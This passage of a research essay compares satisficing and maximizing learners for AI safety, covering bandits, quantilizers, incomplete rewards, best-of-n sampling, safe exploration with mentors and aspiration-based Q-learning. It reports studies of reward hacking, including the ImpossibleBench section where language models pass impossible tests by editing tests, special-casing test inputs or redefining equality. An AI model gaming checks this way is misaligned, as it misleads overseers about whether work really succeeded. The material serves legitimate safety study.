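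A designer who compared learners only by satisficing regret would miss that one rule settles on the exploit 1% of the time and another nearly always does.

An unsafe base distribution can also remove the protection. If the exploit's base probability is 0.05 instead of 0.001 and one arm in ten still meets the target, the learner picks the exploit half the time. The result can also depend on how designers list the options. Everitt and colleagues describe a problem in which one action leads to a state with a high, correctly measured reward and all the others lead to the same corrupt state. If there are many actions, a learner that draws actions at random nearly always reaches the corrupt state. Their agent draws states at random instead and avoids the corrupt one half the time.

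One natural source of safe options is a model that imitates people. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay, suggests drawing from such a model on the condition that the result scores highly. It concludes that this would probably be about as safe as a human but not much more capable, and that the guarantee weakens as one tries to get more out of the model. By the formula, a quantilizer has to accept a million-fold increase in expected harm to reach results that people would achieve one time in a million.

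The target can also be too high. In the next table, the exploit keeps its base probability of 0.001, and fewer and fewer honest arms meet the target as it rises:

| Honest arms that meet the target | Expected draws | Chance of settling on the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 10 | 1% |
| 0.9% | 100 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 50% |
| None | 1,000 | 100% |

In the last row, the learner is as dangerous as a maximizer with unlimited draws. It rejects every honest arm and keeps looking until it finds the exploit. In the support desk example, any target between 0.8 and 1 has this effect if D is an exploit.

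The long search is at least a warning sign. If designers expect one honest arm in ten to meet the target, the probability of fifty failures in a row is only about 0.5%, so they could have the learner stop after fifty draws and ask for help. This limit would reduce the chance of settling on the exploit in the last row from 100% to about 5%. Sat-UCB and SELECT do nearly the opposite, since they maximize when the target is unreachable.

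Choosing a safe target in advance may be hard. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers cannot know beforehand when further optimization will start to do harm, so it calls for a limit on optimization. A reward target could serve as that limit, but its designer would face the same uncertainty about where to set it. The problem is easier when there is a record of honest results. A company that knows how many complaints its staff resolved last year can set a program's target at that level and be fairly sure the program can meet it honestly. It cannot do this if it wants the program to outperform everyone who has done the job before.

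### What the measured reward leaves out

A measured reward can also be accurate but incomplete. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The last two are hard to measure, so the measured reward includes only the first two. True utility is the sum of all four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100, so more of one eventually means less of another.

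Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization of the measured reward converges, every quantity the reward omits falls to its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could take a little more from an omitted quantity and use it to raise a measured one. In their example, true utility first rises and then falls as the system optimizes.

A few numbers show the effect. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none of them can go below 0. The system raises the first two equally and lowers the other two equally, but only as far as it has to:

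| Measured reward (revenue + engagement) | Diversity + well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (start) | 14 | 16 |
| 6 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 14 | 2 | 16 |
| 14.1 (maximum) | 0 | 14.1 |

Heitzig has used this model to argue for satisficing. He wrote in an online discussion that an agent with a modest target would exploit the omitted features less, and that true utility would be much higher. The table supports his claim, since stopping at a measured reward of 6 gives a true utility of 18.8, while a maximizer ends at 14.1.

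But this depends on how the agent reaches its target. It could also get a measured reward of 6 by setting revenue and engagement to 3 and the other two quantities to 0. True utility would then be 6, far worse than under the maximizer. A satisficer doesn't need the resources that a maximizer gets by ruining the omitted quantities, but its target doesn't require it to preserve those quantities. Heitzig's conclusion holds for an agent that moves gradually from the starting state and stops when it reaches the target, or for one with a safety criterion that favours small changes.

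The danger from maximizing may also be smaller than the theorems suggest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under a condition on true utility and the available resources, optimizing an incomplete reward eventually pushes true utility below any given level, provided that some omitted quantity can fall far enough. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that it may not be able to fall that far. In his example, people care equally about happiness and beauty but measure only happiness. If both start at 2, maximizing happiness ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, slightly better than the initial total of 4. If both start at 3, the same end point is worse than the initial total of 6.

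Neth also objects that the condition excludes any true utility with a lower limit, even though an incomplete measure can do damage when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Both objections concern the general theorem, so a target could still help in particular cases. How much it helps depends on what the designers left out of the measure and how far that can fall, which they may not know.

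The model also assumes that the agent can give up some of one quantity to get more of another. The support program cannot do this with four fixed replies, but it could if it wrote its own, as a language model does.

### Choosing the best of many responses

Language models provide a fairly direct test of these ideas. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a model generates $n$ responses to the same prompt. A separate reward model, trained to predict people's preferences, scores each response, and the one with the highest score is kept. The responses are independent draws from a base distribution, and the score is the measured reward.

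Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) that, under fairly mild conditions, expected true reward changes direction at most once as $n$ grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. So once it has risen and begun to fall, drawing more samples will not raise it again.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and set the measured reward equal to the true reward up to a cut-off, above which a higher measured reward meant a lower true one. As $n$ grew, the true reward of the response picked by best-of-$n$, the one with the highest measured reward among $n$ samples, rose and then fell. When the measured reward was misleading for only the top 5% of responses, a softer rule that sometimes picks lower-scoring responses achieved about 10%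 more true reward than best-of-$n$ from about 50 samples on.

The arithmetic for the first acceptable arm also applies here. The best of 50 responses falls in the misleading top 5% about 92% of the time. A rule that accepts the first response in the top 20% would pick a misleading one 25% of the time, however many responses it was allowed to draw. The best of five would be misleading 23% of the time, so drawing only a few responses again works about as well as setting a target.

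In a more realistic experiment, Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, which served as the true reward. They scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, true reward peaked and then fell, while in others the measured reward was misleading from the start, so picking a response at random worked best. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in the accuracy of best-of-$n$ on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Its own method, which scores responses more pessimistically, kept improving as the number of samples grew.

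Khalaf and colleagues also provide an algorithm that finds the best number of samples, beyond which further optimization is harmful. The algorithm needs a set of responses with both measured and true scores, which designers can get if a slower and more reliable judge exists. A reward target could be calibrated in the same way, and would be just as hard to calibrate without such a judge.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, come closest to comparing a satisficer with a maximizer. They study systems in which a safety filter discards responses that score below a threshold and a reward model then picks the best of the rest. The filter makes mistakes, so some unsafe responses get through.

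In the simulation, 39% of responses are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter rejects the other 60%. The unsafe responses that pass have lower true rewards, but their measured rewards vary much more, so a few of them score very highly. The unsafe share of returned responses rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192 samples, and the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. When the system instead picked at random among the responses that passed, the unsafe share stayed close to its starting level however many samples it drew.

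Wachi and colleagues then had a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write 256 responses to each of 714 prompts from tests of harmful behaviour. Llama Guard, a safety model, filtered the responses, and a separate classifier was used to identify which accepted responses were actually unsafe. With one reward model, the unsafe share rose from 9.1% for a single sample to 13.4% for the best of 256, and the gap between it and the share for a random choice kept widening. With another reward model, the unsafe share fell to 6.8%.

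The effect in real responses was therefore much smaller than in the simulation, and its direction depended on the reward model. The second reward model tended to rank safe responses above unsafe ones, and a random choice would have ignored that information. A satisficer is safer than a maximizer only if high measured rewards are less trustworthy than moderate ones, and designers cannot always assume this. Even when it is true, the random choice does not correct the filter's errors, so roughly one response in eleven was unsafe in this experiment.

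Wachi and colleagues' theory also assumes independent samples and a single round of filtering. They expect that repeatedly revising an answer to raise its score might amplify the filter's errors more, but they have not measured this.

### Satisficing on one measure and maximizing another

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) bases "satisficing alignment" on Simon's idea. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. SITAlign adjusts the probabilities of a language model's next words as it generates text, so the model needs no retraining.

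The threshold is based on a small experiment in which a reward model scored responses for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. The language model GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the responses scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, which suggested that raising the score further would gain little. In the main test, SITAlign met its harmlessness threshold and beat an existing method, which maximizes a weighted sum of the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards, by 22.3% on GPT-4's comparisons of helpfulness. The existing method scored higher on harmlessness.

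This is good evidence that a threshold can avoid sacrificing helpfulness needlessly, but weak evidence that it protects against a wrong reward. If nearly 10% of the responses above the threshold are harmful, maximizing helpfulness may favour the harmful ones. In one of the paper's examples, a model trained only for helpfulness recommends a saw and a knife when asked for tools to dismember a body. Wachi and colleagues' results suggest that an imperfect safety threshold can become less reliable when another reward is maximized subject to it. SITAlign limits this somewhat by also penalizing large departures from the original model's behaviour. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether satisficing reduces over-optimization of the reward.

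### When only cheating passes

Programming tasks often have an all-or-nothing target of passing a set of tests. A program that passes gets no further credit for being elegant or fast. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, examined what language models do when no honest program can pass the tests.

They took two existing sets of programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, a test might require a function that checks for prime numbers to return false for 7. In a "one-off" task they changed one expected answer, and in a "conflicting" task they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the instructions, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so a model could pass only by cheating. This corresponds to the last row of the table of rising targets, where only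 exploits are left above the target.

GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with many files. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it, or redefined what it means for two values to be equal. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, which has shorter, self-contained problems.

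An all-or-nothing target gives no reward for exceeding it, and these models still cheated. So capping the reward at a target offers little protection when honest work can't reach the target. But the experiment does not show that satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers in general. It did not compare the target with a graded score, and nobody built these models to choose at random among acceptable programs. An agent that maximizes its chance of passing is a maximizer with a limited utility function, like the second kind of satisficer in the discussion of Armstrong's argument. It has a reason to try anything that makes passing more likely.

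The low figure on LiveCodeBench shows that an agent won't necessarily use an exploit, even when nothing else would work. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest ones, which told it to stop if the tests were flawed. OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the same strict instructions. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but also made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks.

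Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate across all the models from 33% to 38% on conflicting SWE-bench tasks, as one would expect if models turn to exploits after honest attempts fail. It also raised the pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%, so limiting the number of attempts would give up some honest successes.

Zhong and colleagues also let the models end a task if they found an error in it, by submitting a phrase that asked for human intervention. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of performance on the original tasks. It had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. For the OpenAI models, permission to give up on an unreachable target removed most of the cheating, although the target had not changed.

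## Whether searching less avoids dangerous trials

The figures for exploits cover only the option a learner settles on and leave out any harm from its trials. Suppose the support program writes its own replies, and one new reply in a thousand leads the customer to permanently erase files. The program can identify a harmful reply only after a customer has followed it. If every untested option carries a risk like this, a learner that needs fewer trials looks safer, even if its designers only wanted speed.

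### The risk of each trial

If each new option has a probability $p$ of causing a disaster, independently of the others, the chance of at least one disaster in $n$ trials is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 0.001$, this gives:

| New options tried | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 2% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

On these figures, a learner that tries all of a thousand arms to find the best runs a 63% risk. Having a target cuts the risk to 2% for Russo and Van Roy's satisficing learner, because it needs only about 20 tries.

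If a share $q$ of all options meets the target, a learner that draws options at random and keeps the first one that meets it makes $1/q$ draws on average. The expected total harm from its trials is therefore $1/q$ times the expected harm from one random draw. Taylor's bound for quantilizers uses the same factor to limit the expected harm from the learner's final choice.

This calculation assumes that the danger comes from new options and appears at the first trial. Searching less removes only that risk. If every use of any reply, old or new, carries a 0.1% risk, a learner that settles after 20 trials and then uses its choice 980 times also runs a 63% risk over all 1,000 uses.

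### Why an agent that must end up optimal keeps exploring

Some agents must keep searching to meet their designers' requirements. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied one such requirement, asymptotic optimality. An agent's value at any time is the reward it can expect from then on, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled so that the maximum is 1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero with probability 1 in every environment that a computer could simulate. The weak version requires only that the gap's average over time shrink to zero. If two arms pay off two-thirds and one-third of the time, the strong version requires the probability of choosing the better arm to approach 1, while the weak version requires only that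 the share of rounds in which the agent chooses it approach 1.

Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best it can still achieve from its current position. An agent in a trap, where no action leads to good rewards any more, can do no better, so it counts as optimal. Low regret is a stronger requirement because it compares the agent with the best that was possible from the start.

Even the weaker demand is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues assume that the true environment offers no way to secure near-maximal reward forever, which they call the No Heaven assumption. They prove that, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is accessible if the agent keeps meeting some recognizable situation in which a fixed course of action of limited length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability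 $\varepsilon$. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent eventually either is destroyed or loses every recurring opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it could no longer destroy itself.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose an asymptotically optimal agent tries some course of action nine times and never again, although the opportunity keeps arising. Now suppose a second environment has behaved identically so far, but a tenth try there would bring maximal reward forever. The agent has seen the same history in both environments, so it never makes the tenth try in the second one either. It keeps passing up the maximal reward, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every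 course of action infinitely often, including those that could destroy it. If each dangerous try has at least an $\varepsilon$ chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving $n$ separate tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is 37% after 1,000 tries and less than 0.01% after 10,000.

The theorem gives no time scale, and it does not apply to an ordinary bandit problem, where no arm can end the game. It also does not cover every agent that maximizes expected reward. In another of Cohen and colleagues' examples, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing until some unknown step, which may never come, and 1 from then on. The agent starts out 50% confident that the second action will never give a reward, and it discounts each later reward by a further 10%. At the start, trying the second action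 has an expected value of at least 0.59, compared with 0.5 for the first. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never give a reward, and another try is worth at most 0.46. An agent that maximizes expected reward can therefore reasonably stop exploring. The danger comes from requiring optimality in every possible environment, which this agent does not achieve.

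A target removes the requirement in a different way. Once a satisficing learner has found an arm above its target, it has no reason to try another, even if that arm might bring maximal reward forever, so the proof does not apply. But this shows only that the learner is not bound to run into disaster, and its risk still depends on which arms it tries before it stops.

### What a finite number of trials leaves open

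A learner that looks only for a good-enough arm may make many dangerous trials before its target affects which arms it tries. Simple-Sat, for example, begins by trying every arm once. If the arms are a thousand new replies, it incurs the full 63% risk in this opening phase, even though its satisficing regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs.

Even a single trial can be too dangerous. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied an agent that can either act on each input or abstain for a reward of 0. The reward for acting is at most 1, but the possible loss is unlimited. In their worst case, the reward for acting falls steadily with the input's distance from familiar ones, and very distant inputs are so common that the average distance is infinite. Any algorithm that always acts on its first input then has infinite expected regret. An infinite average distance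 is an extreme assumption, but Liaw and Plaut point out that standard bandit algorithms explore in this incautious way when they begin by trying every arm.

The saving also shrinks as the target rises, because the learner keeps searching until it meets the target. The chance of a disaster during the search rises much as the chance of settling on an exploit did, from about 1% if one new reply in ten meets the target to 50% if only one in a thousand does. If no reply can meet the target and new replies never run out, a disaster is certain.

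Constant satisficing regret does not protect against rare disasters, because it only limits the sum of shortfalls in average reward. An arm that pays 0.9 with probability 99.9% and −50 otherwise has an average reward of about 0.85, so it meets a target of 0.75. A learner that uses this arm for a million rounds would have about 1,000 disasters on average, but no satisficing regret. Testing the arm 50 times would probably not reveal the problem, since there is a 95% chance that all 50 uses go well.

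### Targets on each round's reward

The variant by Reverdy and colleagues that applies the target to each round's reward looks more promising here. It uses two thresholds. A round is successful if the reward reaches a level $M$, and an arm is satisfactory if it succeeds often enough:

$$\Pr[\text{reward} \ge M] \ge \Pi.$$

With $M = 0.75$ and $\Pi = 0.95$, however, the arm with the rare disasters passes easily, since it succeeds in 99.9% of rounds. The rule measures how often the reward falls short of $M$, not by how much, so a reward of −50 counts the same as one of 0.74.

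A designer could instead choose the thresholds to rule out disasters, for instance with $M = 0$ and $\Pi = 0.9999$. This would exclude the arm, but the learner would have to check a very small probability. To be 95% confident that an arm causes a disaster in fewer than one round in a thousand, the learner must use it about 3,000 times in a row without one. An arm with exactly that rate would probably cause several disasters in that many uses.

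Reverdy and colleagues offer a shortcut for rewards that follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation. The probability of success depends only on how many standard deviations the arm's average lies above $M$, so the learner can infer how often bad rounds occur without waiting for them. For $\Pi = 0.999$, the average must be about 3.1 standard deviations above $M$.

Rewards that include rare disasters do not follow a bell curve, though. Until the first disaster, the arm in the example gives a reward of 0.9 every time and seems perfectly reliable. If the designers knew its true standard deviation, about 1.6, the formula would give it only a 52% chance of reaching 0.75, and the learner would reject it. Targets on each round's reward therefore help against ordinary variability and against disasters the designers know about, but much less against those the learner would have to discover.

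### Keeping reward above a baseline

Other bandit researchers have tried to limit losses during learning directly. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to improve its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point. The company's existing design is the default arm, with a known average reward $\mu_0$. The learner must keep its total expected reward after every round $t$ at or above

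$$(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share it may lose, here 0.1.

The Conservative UCB algorithm treats the permitted loss as a budget. In each round it selects a candidate arm as UCB1 does, then pessimistically estimates what its total reward would be after using that arm. If this estimate is above the required level, it uses the arm; otherwise it uses the default.

Suppose the support desk's default is reply B, with an average of 0.7. Each use of B adds 0.07 to the budget. An untested reply might earn nothing, which would reduce the budget by 0.63, so the program has to use B nine times before it can try one.

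With high probability, Conservative UCB meets the requirement in every round. This adds some regret, which in the worst case grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$, and Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better. In their simulations with five arms and $\alpha = 0.1$, Conservative UCB's average regret eventually came close to that of ordinary UCB.

The guarantee relies on average rewards never falling below zero. If a new reply could average −50, the program would need 724 uses of B before its first trial, and if there were no lower limit, no number would be enough. Liaw and Plaut make the same point about this family of methods, which generally needs a limit on the loss in any one round and a baseline that exceeds the requirement by some margin. Conservative UCB spreads dangerous trials over time but doesn't prevent them. If it eventually tries a thousand new replies, each with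 a 0.1% risk of an irreversible disaster, the risk of at least one disaster is 63%.

*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which each chosen action must have an expected reward of at least $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's in that round. The learner cannot offset a risky trial with reward from earlier rounds. It can try a new action only if it can predict the reward well enough, for example from actions with similar features.

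*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) adapts the budget to systems that show people two options and learn from which one they prefer. The requirement applies only to the better option in each pair, so any pair that includes the trusted baseline is allowed. In the paper's experiments, the conservative algorithms met the requirement in every round, while the unconstrained versions broke it early in nearly all settings. The requirement protects users from seeing two useless options, but it still allows a harmful option to appear beside an acceptable one.

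The baseline in these methods resembles a target, but a conservative learner that is above its baseline keeps searching for the best arm whenever its budget allows. Suppose that in the support program, reply B is already known to average 0.7. With a target of 0.65, a good-enough learner would never need to try another reply, so it would run no risk from new ones. Conservative UCB would keep looking for D. The target gives better protection here, but the learner would never find anything better than B.

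### Asking for help before an irreversible step

An agent can also learn about a dangerous option by asking someone who knows instead of trying it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that faces a new situation in each round and can either act or ask a mentor what to do. An action's payoff is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. The agent never observes these payoffs.

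The algorithm learns to predict the mentor's choices. It acts on a prediction only if the mentor has already recommended the same action in a similar enough situation, and otherwise it queries the mentor. This assumes local generalization, which means that an action the mentor recommends in one situation would be almost as safe in a similar situation as the mentor's own choice there.

Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's way of choosing is simple enough to learn, the agent's total risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's goes to zero as the planned run gets longer, and so does the share of rounds in which it asks for help. They also prove that without a restriction on how the mentor chooses, any agent that asks for help more and more rarely is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

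This is a much stronger guarantee than constant satisficing regret. The limit for Simple-Sat at the support desk was about 60, which may be acceptable for lost reward. But if each shortfall were a probability of catastrophe, even a total of 1 would be far too high.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the approach to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some steps are irreversible. In their example, an agent chooses between two unknown actions, one leading to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). Without help, it can only guess. Under asymptotic optimality, an agent in Hell still counts as successful. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place, so the agent fails if it ends up in Hell while the mentor reaches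 Heaven. They prove that their agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its requests for help become rarer.

The requests become rarer very slowly when situations are complex. Their number grows roughly like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants, a run of a million steps would take about 32,000 requests with one dimension and 530,000 with ten. The algorithm must also measure similarity between situations perfectly, and Plaut and colleagues say it is not ready for practical use.

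Cohen, Catt and Hutter had earlier proposed an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor act for it, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it earns at least as much reward as the mentor. The agent in Cohen and Hutter (2020), *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, also defers to a mentor, but adds a safeguard when it acts alone. It considers enough of the most probable models of the world to cover, say, 95% of its beliefs, and picks the plan with the best worst case among them. With suitable settings, it will probably never cause a given kind of event unless one has happened before, even if its designers could not define that kind of event. However, the necessary calculations are intractable.

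None of these guarantees depends on a reward target. Mentee and the pessimistic agent both maximize, and the agents of Plaut and colleagues receive no reward signal to compare with a target. In each case the mentor protects the agent, and must be safe and available to do so.

Liaw and Plaut's own algorithm doesn't need a mentor because it can abstain. It acts only on inputs within a certain distance of familiar ones, and stops acting in any part of that region where the evidence shows harm. It still makes some harmful mistakes, but the distance limits how harmful they can be. They prove that no algorithm can be sure of doing well if all the inputs are far from familiar ones.

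A target could still make asking for help less work. Suppose the support staff check every new reply before a customer sees it and catch nine out of ten dangerous ones. The risk then falls from 2% to 0.2% over 20 trials, and from 63% to about 10% over 1,000. If the learner stops after 20 trials, the staff have only 20 replies to check instead of 1,000.

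## Whether bandit results hold for agents that act over many steps

The support program has the same four replies, with the same average rewards, for each customer, no matter which replies it chose before. Every ordinary bandit works this way, but many of the dangers that safety researchers worry about arise because one action changes what an agent can do later.

### What a bandit leaves out

Researchers usually model longer tasks as a Markov decision process. The world is in one of several states, and each action gives a reward and moves the world to a next state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. A policy specifies an action for every state. Michel (2024), in *Algorithms for Satisficing in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a bandit is the special case with only one state.

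Suppose the support program gets a fifth option, asking for access to customers' accounts. The request solves no customer's problem, so as an arm it has an average reward of 0, and a bandit learner gains nothing by continuing to choose it. In a Markov decision process, the same request could lead to a state in which the program can issue refunds, close complaints itself or edit the record of clicks, which would make the request valuable despite its immediate reward of 0. Gaining power, in Turner and Tadepalli's sense, often requires a step like this.

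A bandit learner has no resources to gather and no shutdown to avoid. It also cannot rewrite itself or build a maximizer, which Armstrong feared a satisficer would do. Permanent damage can appear only as a low reward, and every arm is still available afterward. If a satisficer does none of these things in a bandit experiment, that is no evidence that its target prevented them.

Some less dramatic failures also need several steps. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an earlier experiment in which an agent played Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward function. The function gave measured reward for reaching positions likely to lead to true reward, such as the top of a ladder on the way to a key. The agent could collect the reward for the top rung repeatedly, whereas completing the level would end the game and stop all further reward. The trained agent stayed on the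 top rung indefinitely.

A reward target would not necessarily have made the agent leave the top rung. If the rung gives 0.1 per step and completing the level gives 1, an agent with a target of 1 can meet it by standing there for ten steps. This mistake cannot occur in a bandit, because pulling one arm is never a way to reach another.

One can still apply bandit results by treating each policy as an arm. But four actions in each of ten states already make about a million policies, so guarantees that add up a term for every arm become very weak. Michel notes that this count overstates the difficulty, because many policies share actions and trying one helps the learner judge others. Bandit theory also assumes that trying one arm leaves the others unchanged, which is a harder problem to avoid. The assumption holds in a simulator that designers can reset, but a policy tried in the real world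 may change the conditions for the next one.

Taylor's bound on harm, a factor of $1/q$ for a learner that keeps the first acceptable arm when a share $q$ of them is acceptable, also becomes weaker. If the learner makes a fresh choice of this kind at each of $T$ steps, a harmful sequence of actions can become up to

$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{T}$$

times as likely as under the base distribution. Even if half of the options are acceptable at every step, the factor after ten steps is 1,024. A learner that draws whole plans, tests each in a simulator and keeps the first acceptable one still has a factor of $1/q$. So this link between short searches and safe choices can survive in longer tasks, but only if the learner chooses complete plans and can test them harmlessly.

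### Aiming for a fixed fraction of the best

*Aspiration-based Q-learning* is the most direct test of reward targets in both settings. *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a page about the same work, describes it as a final-year bachelor's internship that Heitzig supervised at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The internship lasted two months and was the intern's first project in reinforcement learning, so the results are preliminary.

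The project began with Q-learning, which estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$. This is the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes the action and then follows its policy, with later rewards possibly counting for less. An ordinary Q-learner takes the action with the highest value. The first new version instead aims for

$$\min_a Q(s,a)+\lambda\Big(\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)\Big),$$

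where $\lambda$ is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=1$ the agent maximizes, and at $\lambda=0$ it minimizes. If no action has exactly the required value, it mixes the nearest action above with the nearest one below. At the support desk, $\lambda=0.375$ gives an aim of 0.75, and the agent sends B and C equally often. It never sends D.

Another intern proved that this form of Q-learning converges for every $\lambda$. In a bandit, the average reward rises linearly with $\lambda$, so a designer can choose a fraction and know what average reward it will produce. The experiments confirmed this for repeated bandits. But the relationship looked quadratic in a boat-racing gridworld, and roughly quadratic but noisy in an empty grid with an exit.

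A two-step task shows where the square comes from. Suppose the agent first chooses whether to stop with nothing or continue, and if it continues, it chooses between rewards of 0 and 20. The second choice is worth $20\lambda$ on average, and the agent continues with probability $\lambda$, so its expected total is $20\lambda^2$. With $\lambda=0.5$ it gets 5 on average, although half of the maximum is 10.

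The curve can also bend the other way, which matters more for safety. Suppose an agent has ten chances to use an exploit. Each time, it can use the exploit and finish or wait for the next chance, and it gets nothing if it never uses the exploit. An agent with $\lambda=0.5$ uses the exploit with probability 1/2 at each chance, so the probability that it ever does is 99.9%. If it instead had to make ten correct choices in a row to reach the exploit, each with probability 1/2, the probability would be 0.1%. The same $\lambda$ can therefore produce almost a maximizer or almost a minimizer, depending on the task. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* similarly warns that an agent with $\lambda$ below 1 may still be close enough to maximizing to try to exploit its reward.

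A fixed fraction can also make behaviour needlessly random. Suppose the agent can either stop with 0 or continue, and if it continues, it can take 2 or 6. It could get 2 every time by continuing and taking the 2, but this requires $\lambda=1$ at the first step and $\lambda=0$ at the second. With the same $\lambda$ at both steps, the agent can average 2 only by tossing a coin at each step. It then gets 0 in half of its runs, 2 in a quarter and 6 in a quarter. If getting 6 requires an exploit, the agent uses the exploit in a quarter of its runs, even though it could average 2 without it.

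### Passing a target from one step to the next

The project then gave the agent a target for the whole task. An agent can track such a target by subtracting each reward as it arrives, so if the target is 10 apples and the agent has picked 4, the remaining target is 6. But chance can make the remaining target impossible to meet.

In the project's example, the agent has a target of 10, and its first action leads to one of two situations with equal probability. In the first, it has received 15, so its remaining target is −5, which it cannot reach, and it ends with 15. In the second, it has received 1 and needs 9, which it gets, for a total of 10. The average is 12.5. To average 10, the agent would have to aim for a total of 5 in the second situation to make up for the overshoot in the first. Subtracting what the agent has received from its target cannot produce this correction, because it takes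 into account only what has happened in the current run.

The project's solution is aspiration rescaling, which preserves the target's relative position, as SatisfIA's later planning algorithm does. For each action, the agent estimates the value it expects under its own policy and the values it would expect if it maximized or minimized at the next step only. If the first value lies 40% of the way from the minimizing value to the maximizing value, the agent sets its next target 40% of the way from the value of the worst action to that of the best action in whatever state it reaches. Such a target is always feasible, and if all the estimates are correct, the targets average out to the original one.

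The condition about correct estimates is demanding. Suppose a learner at the support desk mistakenly halves all the values, so that A, B, C and D seem to be worth 0.3, 0.35, 0.4 and 0.5. A maximizer still picks D, because the order is right. An agent with a target of 0.75 also picks D, because no option seems to reach the target and D comes closest. The error therefore makes the restrained agent act like a maximizer.

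Subtraction is more robust to such errors. If an agent collects too much reward early on, its remaining target becomes low or negative, and it can then stop collecting if the task allows it. Rescaling has no such correction. Its three sets of estimates and the policy all depend on one another, so an error in one can spread to the rest.

### What happened in training

The experiments with global targets used neural networks to estimate values, and rescaling was unstable, mainly because inaccurate early estimates led the agent to poor strategies. As the agent explored less, it could get stuck with a strategy that missed the target. In the repeated bandit, the networks underestimated what the agent could achieve. The project partly corrected this by carrying any difference between the current target and the chosen action's estimated value over to the next step.

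Even then, agents in the repeated bandit at first overshot their target. Their value estimates were low early in training, so they chose maximizing actions whatever the target was. Later they learned to avoid reward towards the end of each episode, and their average total fell to the target.

An agent trained this way meets its target by maximizing reward first and holding back afterwards. This counts as a success if only total reward is measured. But if the highest reward comes from an exploit, the agent uses the exploit at the start of every episode, and has already used it throughout early training. The planning algorithm avoids the early overshoot if its model is correct, because the model gives the value of each action from the start.

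The project also tested mixtures of subtraction and rescaling, each with ten different targets, and measured how far the average totals were from the targets. Agents that relied mostly on subtraction came closest, even though subtraction is the method for which the theory offers no general guarantee.

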